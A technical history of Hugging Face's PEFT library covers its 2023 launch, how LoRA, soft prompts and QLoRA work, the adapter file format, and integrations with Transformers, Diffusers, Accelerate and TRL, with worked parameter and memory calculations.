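# The Hugging Face PEFT library: origin and development

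## Why the library was built, and its launch in early 2023

PEFT is an open-source Python library for adapting large pretrained neural networks to new tasks using a fraction of the usual computing resources. Hugging Face released it in early 2023. The company runs a large public collection of machine-learning models and maintains Transformers, a library many people use to load and run them. The latest version listed in *peft* on piwheels, a service that builds Python packages for Raspberry Pi computers, is 0.20.0, dated 28 July 2026.

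PEFT stands for "parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a network learns in training. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on new data, such as labeled tweets to teach it to spot complaints. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, while parameter-efficient fine-tuning freezes the pretrained network (the base model) and trains only a small set of added parameters (the adapter).

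### What full fine-tuning costs

Training a network takes far more memory than running it. To run a model, a graphics processor (GPU) mostly has to hold the weights. To train one, it also has to hold a gradient for each weight, which indicates how to change the weight to reduce the error, and the running averages kept by the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into updates. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps two averages per weight. At four bytes a number, each parameter takes 16 bytes, with 4 for the weight, 4 for its gradient and 8 for the averages. A model with 3 billion parameters therefore takes 12 GB to store and about 48 GB to train, not counting activations, the intermediate results that the GPU keeps to compute gradients. Mixed-precision training divides the bytes differently but usually needs a similar total, because the optimizer keeps a 32-bit copy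 of the weights.

Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, a page of the Transformers documentation, attributes the lower memory use to frozen weights needing no gradients or optimizer averages of their own. The weights themselves must still be stored, as must most of the activations, because the error signal has to travel back through the frozen layers to reach the adapter. Freezing alone therefore cannot reduce memory use below the size of the model.

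Full fine-tuning also takes a lot of storage, because it produces a new model as large as the original for every task. In its launch post, Hugging Face gave the example of mt0-xxl, a multilingual text model that takes up 40 GB on disk. Each further task adds another 40 GB with full fine-tuning, but only a few megabytes with an adapter. Hugging Face also credited these methods with overcoming catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns a new task. Removing the adapter does restore the original model, but the model can still get worse at other things while the adapter is in place.

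### LoRA and soft prompts

The first release offered LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, and three methods that train soft prompts.

LoRA works on the weight matrices inside the network. A layer with matrix W turns an input x into Wx. If W has d rows and k columns, full fine-tuning learns a change with d × k entries. LoRA starts from the hypothesis that the change a task requires is much simpler than that, simple enough to write as the product of two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns. The output of the layer becomes

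h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

Here W stays frozen and training changes only A and B. The rank r sets the number of trainable parameters, which is r(d + k) instead of dk. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model. The constant α scales the learned change, and dividing by r keeps that change's size roughly steady when a user tries a different rank.

In one example, Hugging Face applied LoRA to mt0-large with r = 8 and α = 32, so α/r is 4. The model's attention matrices, which govern how it relates the words of a text to one another, measure 1,024 by 1,024, or 1,048,576 entries each. LoRA trains 8 × 2,048 = 16,384 numbers in place of each matrix. With adapters on two matrices (query and value) in each of the model's 72 attention blocks, it trains 144 × 16,384 = 2,359,296 parameters, or 0.19 percent of the total of 1,231,940,608. The README of the first release,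 preserved as *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning (PEFT)* on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, gives the same number of trained parameters.

Soft prompts leave the weight matrices unchanged. A language model converts each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector. A soft prompt steers the model with vectors that are learned by gradient descent and need not correspond to any token. Prompt tuning, the simplest version, places a few of these vectors before the input. Twenty vectors with a width of 1,024 contain only 20,480 trained numbers. P-tuning also works at the input, but a small auxiliary network generates the vectors during training, which tends to make them easier to learn. Prefix tuning adds trained vectors to the attention computation in every layer, so it has more parameters and influences the model more directly. All three methods lengthen the sequence that the model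 must process, both in training and in use.

### Earlier libraries

Code for these methods already existed. Microsoft had published loralib alongside the LoRA paper. It provided LoRA versions of the standard layers in PyTorch, the framework in which most of these models run, and users replaced the original layers by hand in the model's source code. This suited researchers who had written their own model, but adapting a dozen architectures from Transformers required editing a dozen model definitions. loralib also supported only LoRA.

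AdapterHub, an academic project that began in 2020, started with bottleneck adapters, which are small two-layer networks inside the layers of the base model, and ran a public site where people could share them. By late 2022 its library, adapter-transformers, also supported LoRA and prefix tuning. But the library was a fork of Transformers, a modified copy that users installed in place of the original. Its developers had to merge changes from Transformers and add adapter support to each model class separately, so new Transformers models could take a while to become available in the fork.

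PEFT is a separate package that works on an unmodified Transformers model. A single call to the function get_peft_model prepares the model for training. The library's novelty was its packaging, and it initially offered fewer methods than AdapterHub. The launch post still listed bottleneck adapters among the things to explore "in the coming months".

### Dates and authorship

The GitHub repository was created on 25 November 2022, according to the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, though it may not have been public from that day. Versions 0.0.1 and 0.0.2 both date from 19 January 2023, and version 0.1.0 from 10 February, according to piwheels. Hugging Face also published the launch post on 10 February, "Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Billion-Scale Models on Low-Resource Hardware", by Sourab Mangrulkar and Sayak Paul. Before the launch, the LoRAConfig of the first README was renamed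 LoraConfig, so early adopters had to update their code.

The README includes a citation entry for researchers who use the library. The first version on PyPI lists Mangrulkar and Sylvain Gugger, who had worked on the memory problem before. In June 2022 Hugging Face published their post on training large models by combining Accelerate, the company's library for running training on different hardware, with DeepSpeed, a Microsoft library that spreads the memory load. By the end of January 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, the citation also listed Lysandre Debut, Younes Belkada, Sayak Paul and Benjamin Bossan. Gugger did not co-write the launch post, and Paul, who did, was missing from the first citation. Both versions give the year as 2022, although the first release came out in 2023.

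### The evidence at launch

Hugging Face supported its case with memory measurements on one A100, a data-center GPU with 80 GB of memory, in a machine with more than 64 GB of ordinary memory. The task was to decide whether a tweet contains a complaint, and it came from RAFT, a benchmark of text classification with very few examples. In the table, "CPU" means the machine's ordinary memory, and offloading means that DeepSpeed keeps data there and moves it to the GPU when needed.

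| Base model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA with CPU offloading |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0_3B (3 billion parameters) | 47.14 GB GPU, 2.96 GB CPU | 14.4 GB GPU, 2.96 GB CPU | 9.8 GB GPU, 17.8 GB CPU |
| bloomz-7b1 (7 billion) | out of memory | 32 GB GPU, 3.8 GB CPU | 18.1 GB GPU, 35 GB CPU |
| mt0-xxl (12 billion) | out of memory | 56 GB GPU, 3 GB CPU | 22 GB GPU, 52 GB CPU |

These numbers closely match the expected memory use. T0_3B's weights take 11 GB, and full fine-tuning needs about four times that, or 44 GB, to hold the weights, gradients and optimizer averages. That leaves about 3 GB of the measured 47.14 GB for activations and overhead. With LoRA, the total is 14.4 GB, made up of the same 11 GB of weights and about 3 GB for everything else, so nearly all the savings came from eliminating almost all of the gradients and optimizer averages. By the same rule, full fine-tuning of mt0-xxl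 would need over 190 GB, far more than any single GPU had at the time.

Offloading then moves part of the remainder out of GPU memory, which lets T0_3B fit on consumer cards with 11 GB, such as the GeForce RTX 2080 Ti mentioned in the launch post. Offloading takes more time because the weights must keep crossing a slower connection to the GPU, but the table does not list running times.

Storing the frozen weights in fewer bits also lowers the minimum memory needed for training. The launch post pointed to a free Google Colab notebook that trained LoRA on the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model with 8-bit weights. Six weeks later, Philipp Schmid of Hugging Face used the same combination in the tutorial *Efficient Large Language Model training with LoRA and Hugging Face* (2023) to fine-tune the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 XXL on a single GPU.

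There was less evidence on quality. T0_3B with LoRA scored 0.863 on the complaints task, against 0.892 for an entry using Flan-T5 and 0.897 for a human baseline from crowdworkers. Hugging Face had not tried to improve its score by adjusting the prompt wording or the training settings. The README on PyPI labels the scores accuracy, but RAFT ranks entries by F1, which balances missed complaints against false alarms. The adapter file was 19 MB, compared with 11 GB for the base model.

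This result shows that a model with 3 billion parameters can learn a real task, and perform it nearly as well as people do, when only an adapter almost 600 times smaller is trained. It does not show that LoRA equals full fine-tuning, because the table contains no fully fine-tuned T0_3B. Flan-T5 is a different model with different prior training, and the gap of 0.029 could come from that as easily as from the method. The task is also undemanding, since RAFT supplies 50 labeled examples and the answer is one of two labels. A low-rank change that suffices for this might not suffice for learning a large body of new material or writing long texts. The 100 percent accuracy in the README's training log was measured on the training examples, so it doesn't show how well the model classifies unseen tweets.

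A less prominent example in the README makes a fairer comparison. Hugging Face trained LayoutLM, a model for reading documents, to label the fields in FUNSD, a collection of scanned forms, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. LoRA trained 0.62 percent of the parameters and produced a 2.8 MB adapter. Without any search for better settings, it reached an F1 score of 0.777, slightly below the 0.786 from full fine-tuning. This is only one pair of results on one dataset.

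The launch post also stated that parameter-efficient methods do better than full fine-tuning when data is scarce. *Empirical Analysis of the Strengths and Weaknesses of PEFT Techniques for LLMs* (Pu et al., 2023) found that these methods converge more slowly than full fine-tuning when there is little data. Both can be true, because the first claim is about the final score and the second is about the number of steps needed to reach it. But a user with 50 examples will probably need more steps, which would offset some of the saving per step.

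In the README, Hugging Face reported the GPU memory needed to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4, which generates images from text. Full fine-tuning took 27.5 GB, LoRA took 15.5 GB, and LoRA with gradient checkpointing took 8.12 GB. The final adapter was 8.8 MB. Gradient checkpointing saves memory by discarding activations and recomputing them later, and it also works with full fine-tuning. The fair measure of LoRA's contribution is therefore the drop from 27.5 GB to 15.5 GB. Hugging Face published no measure of image quality with these figures.

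### Gaps in the first release

The README listed what did not work yet. A model with prompt tuning or P-tuning could not use generate, the Transformers function for producing text, because the function required token numbers and these two methods feed the model vectors that have none. With models that turn one text into another, users of either method also had to remove the predictions for the soft prompt from the output themselves before scoring it. Support also varied by model and task. All four methods worked with GPT-2 and BLOOM for generating text, but only two worked with BERT and one with DeBERTa for labeling individual words.

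Training across several GPUs worked less well. At the top of the README, Mangrulkar and Gugger advertised integration with PyTorch's FSDP (Fully Sharded Data Parallel), which splits a model's weights, gradients and optimizer averages among GPUs. Further down, they conceded that their FSDP example saved no GPU memory, and linked to an open bug report in which FSDP with CPU offloading used 1.65 times more GPU memory when most parameters were frozen. Training with DeepSpeed, which produced the lowest figures in the memory table, depended on a proposed change to how DeepSpeed handles frozen weights. The backlog at the end of the README listed adding tests, adding more examples, and considering two more methods, (IA)³ and UniPELT.

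## How PEFT attaches, trains and saves an adapter

Adapting a model with PEFT takes a base model, a configuration object and one function call. The code below attaches LoRA to mt0-large, as in the first README, but uses current class names.

```python
from transformers import AutoModelForSeq2SeqLM
from peft import LoraConfig, TaskType, get_peft_model

base = AutoModelForSeq2SeqLM.from_pretrained("bigscience/mt0-large")
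config = LoraConfig(
    task_type=TaskType.SEQ_2_SEQ_LM,
    r=8,
    lora_alpha=32,
    lora_dropout=0.1,
    target_modules=["q", "v"],
)
model = get_peft_model(base, config)
model.print_trainable_parameters()
```

### Configuring the adapter

LoraConfig (LoRAConfig in version 0.0.1) holds the settings. The arguments r and lora_alpha are the rank and the constant α in the LoRA formula. The dropout setting makes PEFT set a random tenth of the adapter's input values to zero at each training step, a common way to reduce overfitting. The task type, here turning one text into another, determines which of PEFT's wrapper classes the user gets.

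The target modules are the layers that receive an adapter. In mt0-large, the query and value layers are named "q" and "v". A short name is enough because PEFT compares it with the end of each layer's full name. In Hugging Face's *Quicktour*, q_proj selects the query layer in every block of a Llama model. Users can supply a regular expression for more complicated selections.

The first README did not list any target modules. PEFT has defaults for the architectures it recognizes and raises an error for others, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA* reference page. Setting the target modules to "all-linear" selects every linear layer except the output layer.

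### Replacing layers in the base model

The function get_peft_model replaces each matching layer in the base model with a LoRA layer. The new layer contains the original layer, with its weight matrix W frozen, and adds the trainable matrices A and B. PEFT also freezes the rest of the model. The function returns a PeftModel, a wrapper with methods for saving, loading and switching adapters.

PEFT makes these replacements in the base model itself, because a copy would take up more memory. After the call, the variable `base` in the example therefore refers to a model that contains LoRA layers. Running `base` after training the adapter gives the adapted model's output, not the original model's.

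### The forward pass and training

Each adapted layer computes h = Wx + (α/r)BAx. PEFT first runs the frozen layer to get Wx. It then multiplies x by A, which reduces 1,024 numbers to 8, and multiplies the result by B, which expands it to 1,024 again, so it does not have to build the full 1,024 by 1,024 matrix BA. It scales the resulting vector by α/r and adds it to Wx. Multiplying by A and B adds 16,384 operations per token to the 1,048,576 that W requires, or 1.6 percent. The actual slowdown is usually larger because a GPU handles several small operations less efficiently than one large one.

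While B starts at zero, PEFT fills A with random numbers by default. The gradients show why only one of the matrices should be zero. If g is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the layer's output h, then for a single input

∂L/∂B = (α/r) g(Ax)ᵀ and ∂L/∂A = (α/r) Bᵀgxᵀ

With B at zero, the gradient for A is zero in the first step, but the gradient for B is not, because Ax is nonzero. After B changes, both matrices can be trained. If both started at zero, both gradients would be zero and the adapter would never change. If both started at random values, the adapter would alter the model's output before any training. PyTorch's fine-tuning library, torchtune, also starts A at random values and B at zero.

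A PeftModel is an ordinary PyTorch model, so it works with Transformers' Trainer class, Accelerate, or a custom training loop. At 16 bytes per trained parameter, full fine-tuning of mt0-large needs 19.7 GB for the weights, gradients and optimizer averages. With LoRA, the frozen weights take 4.9 GB, and the adapter takes 38 MB, including its gradients and optimizer averages. Activations take additional memory in both cases.

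### Counting the trained parameters

The last line of the example prints 2,359,296 trained parameters, the number Hugging Face reported at launch. This number follows exactly from the model's dimensions. mt0-large has the same architecture as Google's mT5-large, whose configuration file on Hugging Face lists 24 encoder layers, which process the input, and 24 decoder layers, which generate the output. Each encoder layer has one attention block, and each decoder layer has two, one for the text generated so far and one for the input. The model therefore has 24 + 48 = 72 attention blocks, each with one query matrix and one value matrix, for a total of 144 matrices.

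Each block has 16 attention heads, parallel units that each work with 64 numbers. Since 16 × 64 equals the model's width of 1,024, the 144 matrices are square, and rank-8 LoRA adds 16,384 parameters to each.

At four bytes each, the adapter's parameters take 9.4 MB. The full weight file is 4.92 GB, about 520 times larger, according to the *mt0-large* page from BigScience, the research collaboration that trained the model. The same calculation gives 19 MB for an adapter for T0_3B, whose attention matrices are twice as wide, matching the adapter size in the launch post.

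The printed total of 1,231,940,608 includes the adapter, so the base model alone has 1,229,581,312 parameters. Including the adapter in the total hardly affects the 0.19 percent here, but it matters more for larger adapters. With "all-linear", LoRA would also cover the other attention matrices and the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The number of trainable parameters would rise to 9,142,272, nearly four times as many, or 0.74 percent of the total.

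### How soft prompts differ

Soft-prompt methods use the same get_peft_model function but leave the base model's layers in place. Instead, PeftModel contains a prompt encoder, a small module that holds or generates the trained vectors. According to Hugging Face's *Models*, the reference page for PeftModel, the prompt encoder exists only for soft-prompt methods.

With prompt tuning and P-tuning, PeftModel converts the user's tokens into vectors, puts the trained vectors in front of them, and passes the combined sequence to the base model. Prefix tuning uses the key-value cache, where a language model stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. PeftModel fills the start of this cache with trained keys and values, which the model attends to as if they came from earlier tokens.

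The number of trained parameters therefore depends on the prompt's length. In one of Hugging Face's examples, a 20-token prefix for GPT-2 Large has 1,843,200 parameters. This is 20 tokens × 36 layers × 2 (a key and a value) × 1,280 (the model's width).

### Saving and loading

Calling model.save_pretrained("my-adapter") writes the trained parameters to one file and the configuration to another. Neither file contains the base model's weights. PEFT also generates a README that describes the adapter but isn't needed to load it.

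According to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, the weight file, adapter_model.safetensors, pairs each matrix with the name of its layer. One name for a BERT model is base_model.model.encoder.layer.0.attention.self.query.lora_A.weight. The prefix base_model.model comes from the two wrappers that PEFT puts around the original model, and the rest identifies matrix A of the query layer in the first block. Soft prompts don't have this prefix because they don't belong to a layer of the base model.

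The second file, adapter_config.json, contains the settings. In the mt0-large example, its main entries are:

```json
{
  "peft_type": "LORA",
  "base_model_name_or_path": "bigscience/mt0-large",
  "task_type": "SEQ_2_SEQ_LM",
  "target_modules": ["q", "v"],
  "r": 8,
  "lora_alpha": 32
}
```

Some of this information cannot be recovered from the weights. If someone converted the adapter from another format and left out lora_alpha, PEFT would use its default of 8, and the scaling factor α/r would drop from 4 to 1. The adapter would load without an error but have a quarter of its intended effect at each layer.

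The entry base_model_name_or_path gives the base model's name or location on disk, optionally with a revision that identifies one version. The format has no checksum of the base weights, so an adapter can load onto a different model whose layers have the same names and sizes, and produce poor results without warning.

To load the adapter, the user first loads the base model and then attaches the saved files:

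```python
from peft import PeftModel

base = AutoModelForSeq2SeqLM.from_pretrained("bigscience/mt0-large")
model = PeftModel.from_pretrained(base, "my-adapter")
```

To load a saved adapter, PEFT reads its configuration, replaces the same layers it replaced for training, and fills in the saved matrices. It freezes the adapter by default, so a user who wants to continue training must set is_trainable=True. Shortcut classes such as AutoPeftModelForCausalLM also load the base model named in the configuration.

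Some tasks need a layer that the base model lacks. A classifier, for instance, usually gets a new output layer with random starting weights, and a low-rank change to that layer would not be enough. The modules_to_save setting lists layers for PEFT to train in full and save with the adapter. In one example, Hugging Face used it for a classification layer alongside LoRA with r = 16, and trained 667,493 parameters in total. That total is consistent with a 12-layer image model with a width of 768, where LoRA accounts for 589,824 parameters and a classification layer with 101 output categories accounts for the other 77,669.

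This option can make an adapter much larger. Listing the input embeddings of mt0-large, which hold one vector for each of about 250,000 tokens, would add 256 million trained parameters and roughly 1 GB to a 9.4 MB file.

Early versions of PEFT saved the weights as adapter_model.bin, which relies on pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file can contain instructions that run when someone opens it, so a malicious adapter on a public site could take over the computer of anyone who loads it. In July 2023, PEFT 0.4.0 added the option to save weights as safetensors, a format that holds only arrays of numbers and their descriptions. Hugging Face's *Models* for version 0.6.1 still shows the older format as the default, but version 0.7.0 switched the default to safetensors in December 2023. PEFT can still read the older files, but since version 0.13.0 it has by default loaded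 them in a restricted PyTorch mode meant to accept only weights.

### Switching and disabling adapters

A base model can hold several adapters of the same kind. Each LoRA layer stores separate A and B matrices for each adapter, under a name the user chooses. load_adapter adds a saved adapter, and set_adapter selects which one is active. Ten adapters of the size in the example would add 94 MB to the base model's 4.9 GB, while ten fully fine-tuned models would take 49 GB.

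Users can also turn the adapter off temporarily with disable_adapter, for example to compare the model's answers with and without it. This restores the base model's output only if training did not change the original parameters. LoraConfig has an option to train biases, the constants that many layers add to their output. Hugging Face warns that with this option on, the model's output differs from the base model's even with the adapter disabled.

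### Merging an adapter into its base model

An active LoRA adapter adds two small multiplications to every adapted layer. Merging removes them by adding the learned change to the weight matrix:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The merged matrix is the same size as the original, so the merged model runs as fast as the base model. Merging gives the largest speedup for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. When LoRA targets the experts' weights directly, PEFT computes the change for every expert, including those the token does not use. Hugging Face therefore recommends merging these adapters before use.

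PEFT has two methods for merging an adapter. The first, merge_and_unload, discards A and B and returns a model without PEFT layers. The second, merge_adapter, keeps both matrices in memory so unmerge_adapter can later subtract the change. With 16-bit weights, rounding can leave the restored weights slightly different from the originals.

After calling merge_and_unload, the user can no longer disable the adapter or switch to another. Saving the merged mt0-large also produces a 4.92 GB file, so the storage savings are lost. But the merged model no longer needs PEFT or a separate base model, which helps when the people who will run it cannot get the base model.

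### Changing the method

The function call, training loop and saving step stay the same when a user tries another method. To replace LoRA with prefix tuning in the example, only the configuration has to change:

```python
from peft import PrefixTuningConfig

config = PrefixTuningConfig(
    task_type=TaskType.SEQ_2_SEQ_LM,
    num_virtual_tokens=20,
)
```

Hugging Face's prefix-tuning notebook follows this pattern and imports the same get_peft_model function. The shared interface makes it easy to compare methods, but a fair comparison still takes work because a LoRA rank of 8 has no equivalent prefix length, and a learning rate that suits LoRA may be wrong for a soft prompt.

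Adapter methods also differ in which layers they support. Nearly all work on linear layers, but Hugging Face's *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods* states that some do not support embedding layers, which matter for adding vocabulary, or convolutional layers, which many image models use. LoHa and LoKr, two relatives of LoRA that build the weight change from different matrix products, gained support for one-dimensional convolutions only in version 0.18.0 (November 2025), according to a copy of the release notes on SourceForge.

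An adapter can be merged only if its effect is a fixed change to the weights. A soft prompt has no weight matrix to merge into. Activated LoRA is a variant that adapts only the tokens from the start of a chosen trigger sequence onward. It cannot be merged either, because the same matrix would have to change for some tokens and not for others.

Some methods also do not work on a quantized base model, and others can train on one but not merge into it. PEFT 0.9.0 (February 2024) added LoRA support for two quantization formats, AWQ and AQLM, but merge_and_unload did not yet work with either, according to the release notes reproduced by Safety, a company that checks Python packages for vulnerabilities. Users of those formats had to keep the adapter attached, which required extra computation.

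## Integrations and growth in 2023 and 2024

At launch, users called PEFT directly and worked with the PeftModel wrapper it returned. During 2023, Hugging Face made the layer-replacing code available without the wrapper and built it into Transformers and Diffusers, its library for image generation. Users of those libraries could then load, switch and mix adapters without a PeftModel. PEFT also became practical for much larger models, first by quantizing base models to 4 bits and then by splitting the quantized models across several GPUs.

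### Training on a 4-bit base model

PEFT 0.4.0 (July 2023) added QLoRA, which trains LoRA adapters on a base model stored in 4 bits per weight. Tim Dettmers, the first author of the QLoRA paper, wrote the change to PEFT, according to NewReleases' *QLoRA Support*, a copy of the release notes. Dettmers also created bitsandbytes, the library that handles the 4-bit storage.

Four bits can distinguish only 16 values. bitsandbytes divides a weight matrix into small blocks, typically of 64 weights, and stores one scaling constant per block and one of 16 levels per weight. Just before a layer's multiplication, it converts the weights back to 16-bit numbers, and it discards the converted copy afterwards. If Q is the stored matrix and D(Q) the converted one, the layer computes

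h = D(Q)x + (α/r)BAx

A and B stay in 16 or 32 bits. In the backward pass, where g is again the gradient of the loss with respect to h, the error signal for the previous layer is

∂L/∂x = D(Q)ᵀg + (α/r)AᵀBᵀg

The first term passes through the frozen 4-bit weights, but training doesn't require a gradient for Q itself. The base model can therefore be stored at a precision too low for training the adapter. Each optimizer step usually changes a trained number by far less than the gap between neighboring 4-bit levels, so rounding would erase the change. The adapter also learns from the outputs of the quantized model, so training can make up for some of the rounding error in the base weights.

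The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take 14 GB at 16 bits each and about 3.5 GB at 4 bits, plus a little for the scaling constants, but the GPU has to convert each layer's 4-bit weights every time it uses them. The matching change to Transformers, recorded on GitHub as *4-bit QLoRA via bitsandbytes (4-bit base model + LoRA)*, also added paged optimizers, which can move the optimizer's running averages to ordinary memory when the GPU runs short.

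PEFT 0.6.0 (November 2023) could merge LoRA adapters into 4-bit and 8-bit weights, although the merged weights must be rounded again, which can lose part of what the adapter learned. According to the notes on NewReleases, version 0.8.0 (January 2024) introduced the "all-linear" setting because the QLoRA paper had reported better results with adapters on every linear layer than on the query and value layers alone. Since 0.12.0 (July 2024), PEFT has kept adapter weights in 32 bits by default even when the base model is in 16 bits, which takes more memory but makes training more stable.

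### Injecting adapters without a wrapper

Other libraries had trouble with PeftModel because it is a different Python class from the model inside it. Transformers has its own classes for loading, saving and running models, and its developers wanted adapter support without handing the whole process over to PEFT. Younes Belkada of Hugging Face met this problem in July 2023. Posting as younesbelkada (2023), Belkada proposed a function that puts adapter layers into a model and returns the same model:

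```python
from peft import LoraConfig, inject_adapter_in_model

config = LoraConfig(r=8, lora_alpha=32, target_modules=["q", "v"])
base = inject_adapter_in_model(config, base)
```

If `base` is mt0-large, it keeps its original Transformers class after this call, but its query and value layers now contain LoRA matrices. Code written for the original class still works. The December 2023 README on PyPI demonstrates the function on a three-layer toy network that doesn't use Transformers.

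Injection only suits methods that work inside a model's layers. Belkada listed LoRA, AdaLoRA and (IA)³. AdaLoRA distributes a limited number of trained parameters unevenly among layers, and (IA)³ multiplies a layer's activations by learned vectors. Soft prompts still require PeftModel because it contains their prompt encoder.

Belkada's first draft duplicated the code that finds and replaces layers. Benjamin Bossan, another PEFT developer, suggested building the usual LoRA object and returning only the model inside it, so that a fix to PEFT would apply to both routes. The final function works this way. Patrick von Platen, who worked on Diffusers, pointed out that injection still froze all the original weights, even for a user who only wanted to load a finished adapter. Bossan merged the change on 7 August and left this problem for a later change. The function came out in version 0.5.0 on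 22 August. NewReleases' *pypi peft 0.5.0* describes it as a way to use PEFT as a "utility library".

### Transformers

Belkada developed the Transformers integration alongside the new function. younesbelkada (2023) proposed giving ordinary Transformers models the load_adapter and set_adapter methods that PeftModel already had, and an add_adapter method for creating new adapters. At the request of Sylvain Gugger, a co-author of PEFT's first release, from_pretrained also accepts an adapter's name and loads the base model along with the adapter, as PEFT's own shortcut classes do.

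Mangrulkar questioned why Transformers needed its own loading code when PeftModel already had some, since a change to one could leave the other out of date. Belkada preferred to control each loading step separately. One step removes the prefix `base_model.model` from the names in the adapter file, because the prefix refers to wrappers that a Transformers model with injected layers does not have. Transformers saves adapters in PEFT's format, so either library can read them.

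Transformers 4.32.0 was probably the first version with the PEFT integration. Its release notes on NewReleases list a fix to the integration's tests but do not announce the integration itself. A copy of the notes by overctrl (2023) dates them 22 August 2023, the day PEFT 0.5.0 was released. According to NewReleases, Transformers 4.33 followed in early September with more fixes, including one to how add_adapter saved its configuration.

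Belkada left soft prompts and merging out to keep the integration simple. In *Load adapters with 🤗 PEFT*, part of the Transformers 4.33.2 documentation, Hugging Face refers users who want soft prompts to PEFT itself. The integration still doesn't support soft prompts, according to the current Transformers documentation, but it now covers all of PEFT's other methods.

### Diffusers

People who generate images often collect LoRA adapters, each trained to produce a certain style, character or object. Diffusers already had its own code for loading these adapters, and version 0.21.0 could merge them into the base weights for speed, according to NewReleases' *pypi diffusers 0.21.0*. In PEFT 0.4.0, an outside contributor with the username kovalexal had also added scripts to convert adapters between PEFT's format and those common on Civitai, a site for sharing image models.

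Diffusers began using PEFT to run LoRA adapters in version 0.22.0 (November 2023). Injection suited Diffusers well because an image generator such as Stable Diffusion consists of several models. A text encoder, usually from Transformers, processes the prompt, and a separate Diffusers network produces the image. An adapter can affect both, and injection leaves their classes unchanged. Von Platen had predicted in the Transformers review that Diffusers would be able to use the new design.

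The example in NewReleases' *pypi diffusers 0.22.0* loads two adapters for Stable Diffusion XL, one for toy-like faces and one for pixel art, and names them "toy" and "pixel". A single call on the image generator, here `pipe`, then mixes them:

```python
pipe.set_adapters(["pixel", "toy"], adapter_weights=[0.5, 1.0])
```

Each layer that both adapters target then adds half of the pixel-art adapter's change and all of the toy adapter's change to its usual output. Users can adjust the proportions without more training. Combining adapters this way required PEFT to run several at once, which version 0.6.0 introduced as an experimental feature, according to NewReleases. The same release allowed different ranks and α values for different layers.

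### Accelerate and a 70-billion-parameter model on two GPUs

PEFT depends on Accelerate, which needs no adapter-specific code. A user answers a questionnaire about the available hardware, and Accelerate saves the answers in a configuration file. The same training script can then run on one GPU, on several, or with some of the data in main memory. To run a trained model, Accelerate can also split its layers among GPUs, main memory and disk.

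Accelerate uses DeepSpeed or PyTorch's FSDP to train on several GPUs. Stage 3 of DeepSpeed's ZeRO method (ZeRO-3) splits a model among GPUs much as FSDP does. When the computation reaches a layer, the GPUs exchange their slices of it, use the full layer, and then discard the slices they received.

Frozen weights complicated this. FSDP joins the parameters of a group of layers into one long array, and it originally required the parameters in each array to be either all frozen or all trainable. PEFT therefore provided a rule for putting adapter layers in their own groups. But according to the December 2023 README, the FSDP example still saved no GPU memory.

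QLoRA was also difficult to combine with FSDP because bitsandbytes packed its 4-bit weights into arrays of 8-bit integers, while FSDP required floating-point numbers. bitsandbytes 0.43.0 solved this by storing the same bits in an array labeled as floating-point, which FSDP can slice and reassemble without interpreting the contents. PEFT 0.10.0 (March 2024) used this to support QLoRA with both FSDP and ZeRO-3. This support also required Accelerate 0.28.0 and recent versions of Transformers and TRL.

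According to the notes on NewReleases, Hugging Face announced that users could now fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on two GPUs with 24 GB each. The model's weights take 140 GB in 16 bits and 35 GB in 4 bits. The 4-bit weights are too large for one card, but splitting them across two puts 17.5 GB on each, leaving about 6.5 GB per card for the adapter, its optimizer averages, the activations and the layer in use. Each of the model's 80 layers takes less than half a gigabyte in 4 bits.

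Users could already split a model by putting the first half of its layers on one GPU and the rest on another. In the simplest version of this setup, one GPU waits while the other works. With FSDP, both GPUs process different training examples at the same time, but they have to exchange weights constantly, and consumer cards often have slow connections. The release notes show that the model fits but list no running times.

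### TRL and human feedback

TRL is Hugging Face's library for training language models after pretraining, including by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The most common early method used four models: an actor that generates answers, a critic that estimates the expected reward, a reward model that scores the answers, and a reference model that keeps the actor from moving too far from its starting point.

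With full fine-tuning, these can be four large networks. For a model with 7 billion parameters in 16 bits, four copies take 56 GB before counting gradients or optimizer averages. PEFT 0.3.0 (May 2023) introduced support for several adapters on one base model, and Hugging Face recommended it for this case in the release notes on NewReleases. One 14 GB base model can fill all four roles, with different adapters for the roles that need training. If training started from the unmodified base model, switching off the adapters gives the reference model without another copy. The GPU still has to run the base model separately for each role, so this saves memory but not computation.

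By December 2023, PEFT's README linked to two examples in TRL. One trains GPT-2 to write positive text. The other, StackLLaMA, uses adapters in all three of its stages: learning from example answers, training the reward model, and reinforcement learning. TRL also gained 4-bit QLoRA training.

### Combining several adapters into one

Running several adapters at once takes extra computation for each one. The add_weighted_adapter method avoids this by combining existing LoRA adapters into a single new one. Unlike merging adapters into the base model, this leaves the base weights unchanged. PEFT 0.5.0 offered three ways to combine adapters, which differ in how closely the result matches the sum of the original adapters' weight updates.

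The linear method adds the A matrices together and the B matrices together. For two adapters with equal weights, leaving out the scaling factors, the result is

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The first two terms are the changes the user wants. The last two combine half of one adapter with half of the other, and neither adapter learned them. The method is fast and keeps the rank the same, but requires adapters of equal rank and can distort their effects.

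Concatenation avoids the extra terms by placing the B matrices side by side and stacking the A matrices. The product of the two combined matrices is exactly B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, but the new adapter's rank is the sum of the original ranks. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, two rank-8 adapters with 16,384 parameters each become one rank-16 adapter with 32,768.

The SVD (singular value decomposition) method first computes the full sum of the changes. It then finds the closest approximation of whatever rank the user chooses and splits it into a new A and B. This keeps the adapter small, but decomposing every full-size matrix takes time.

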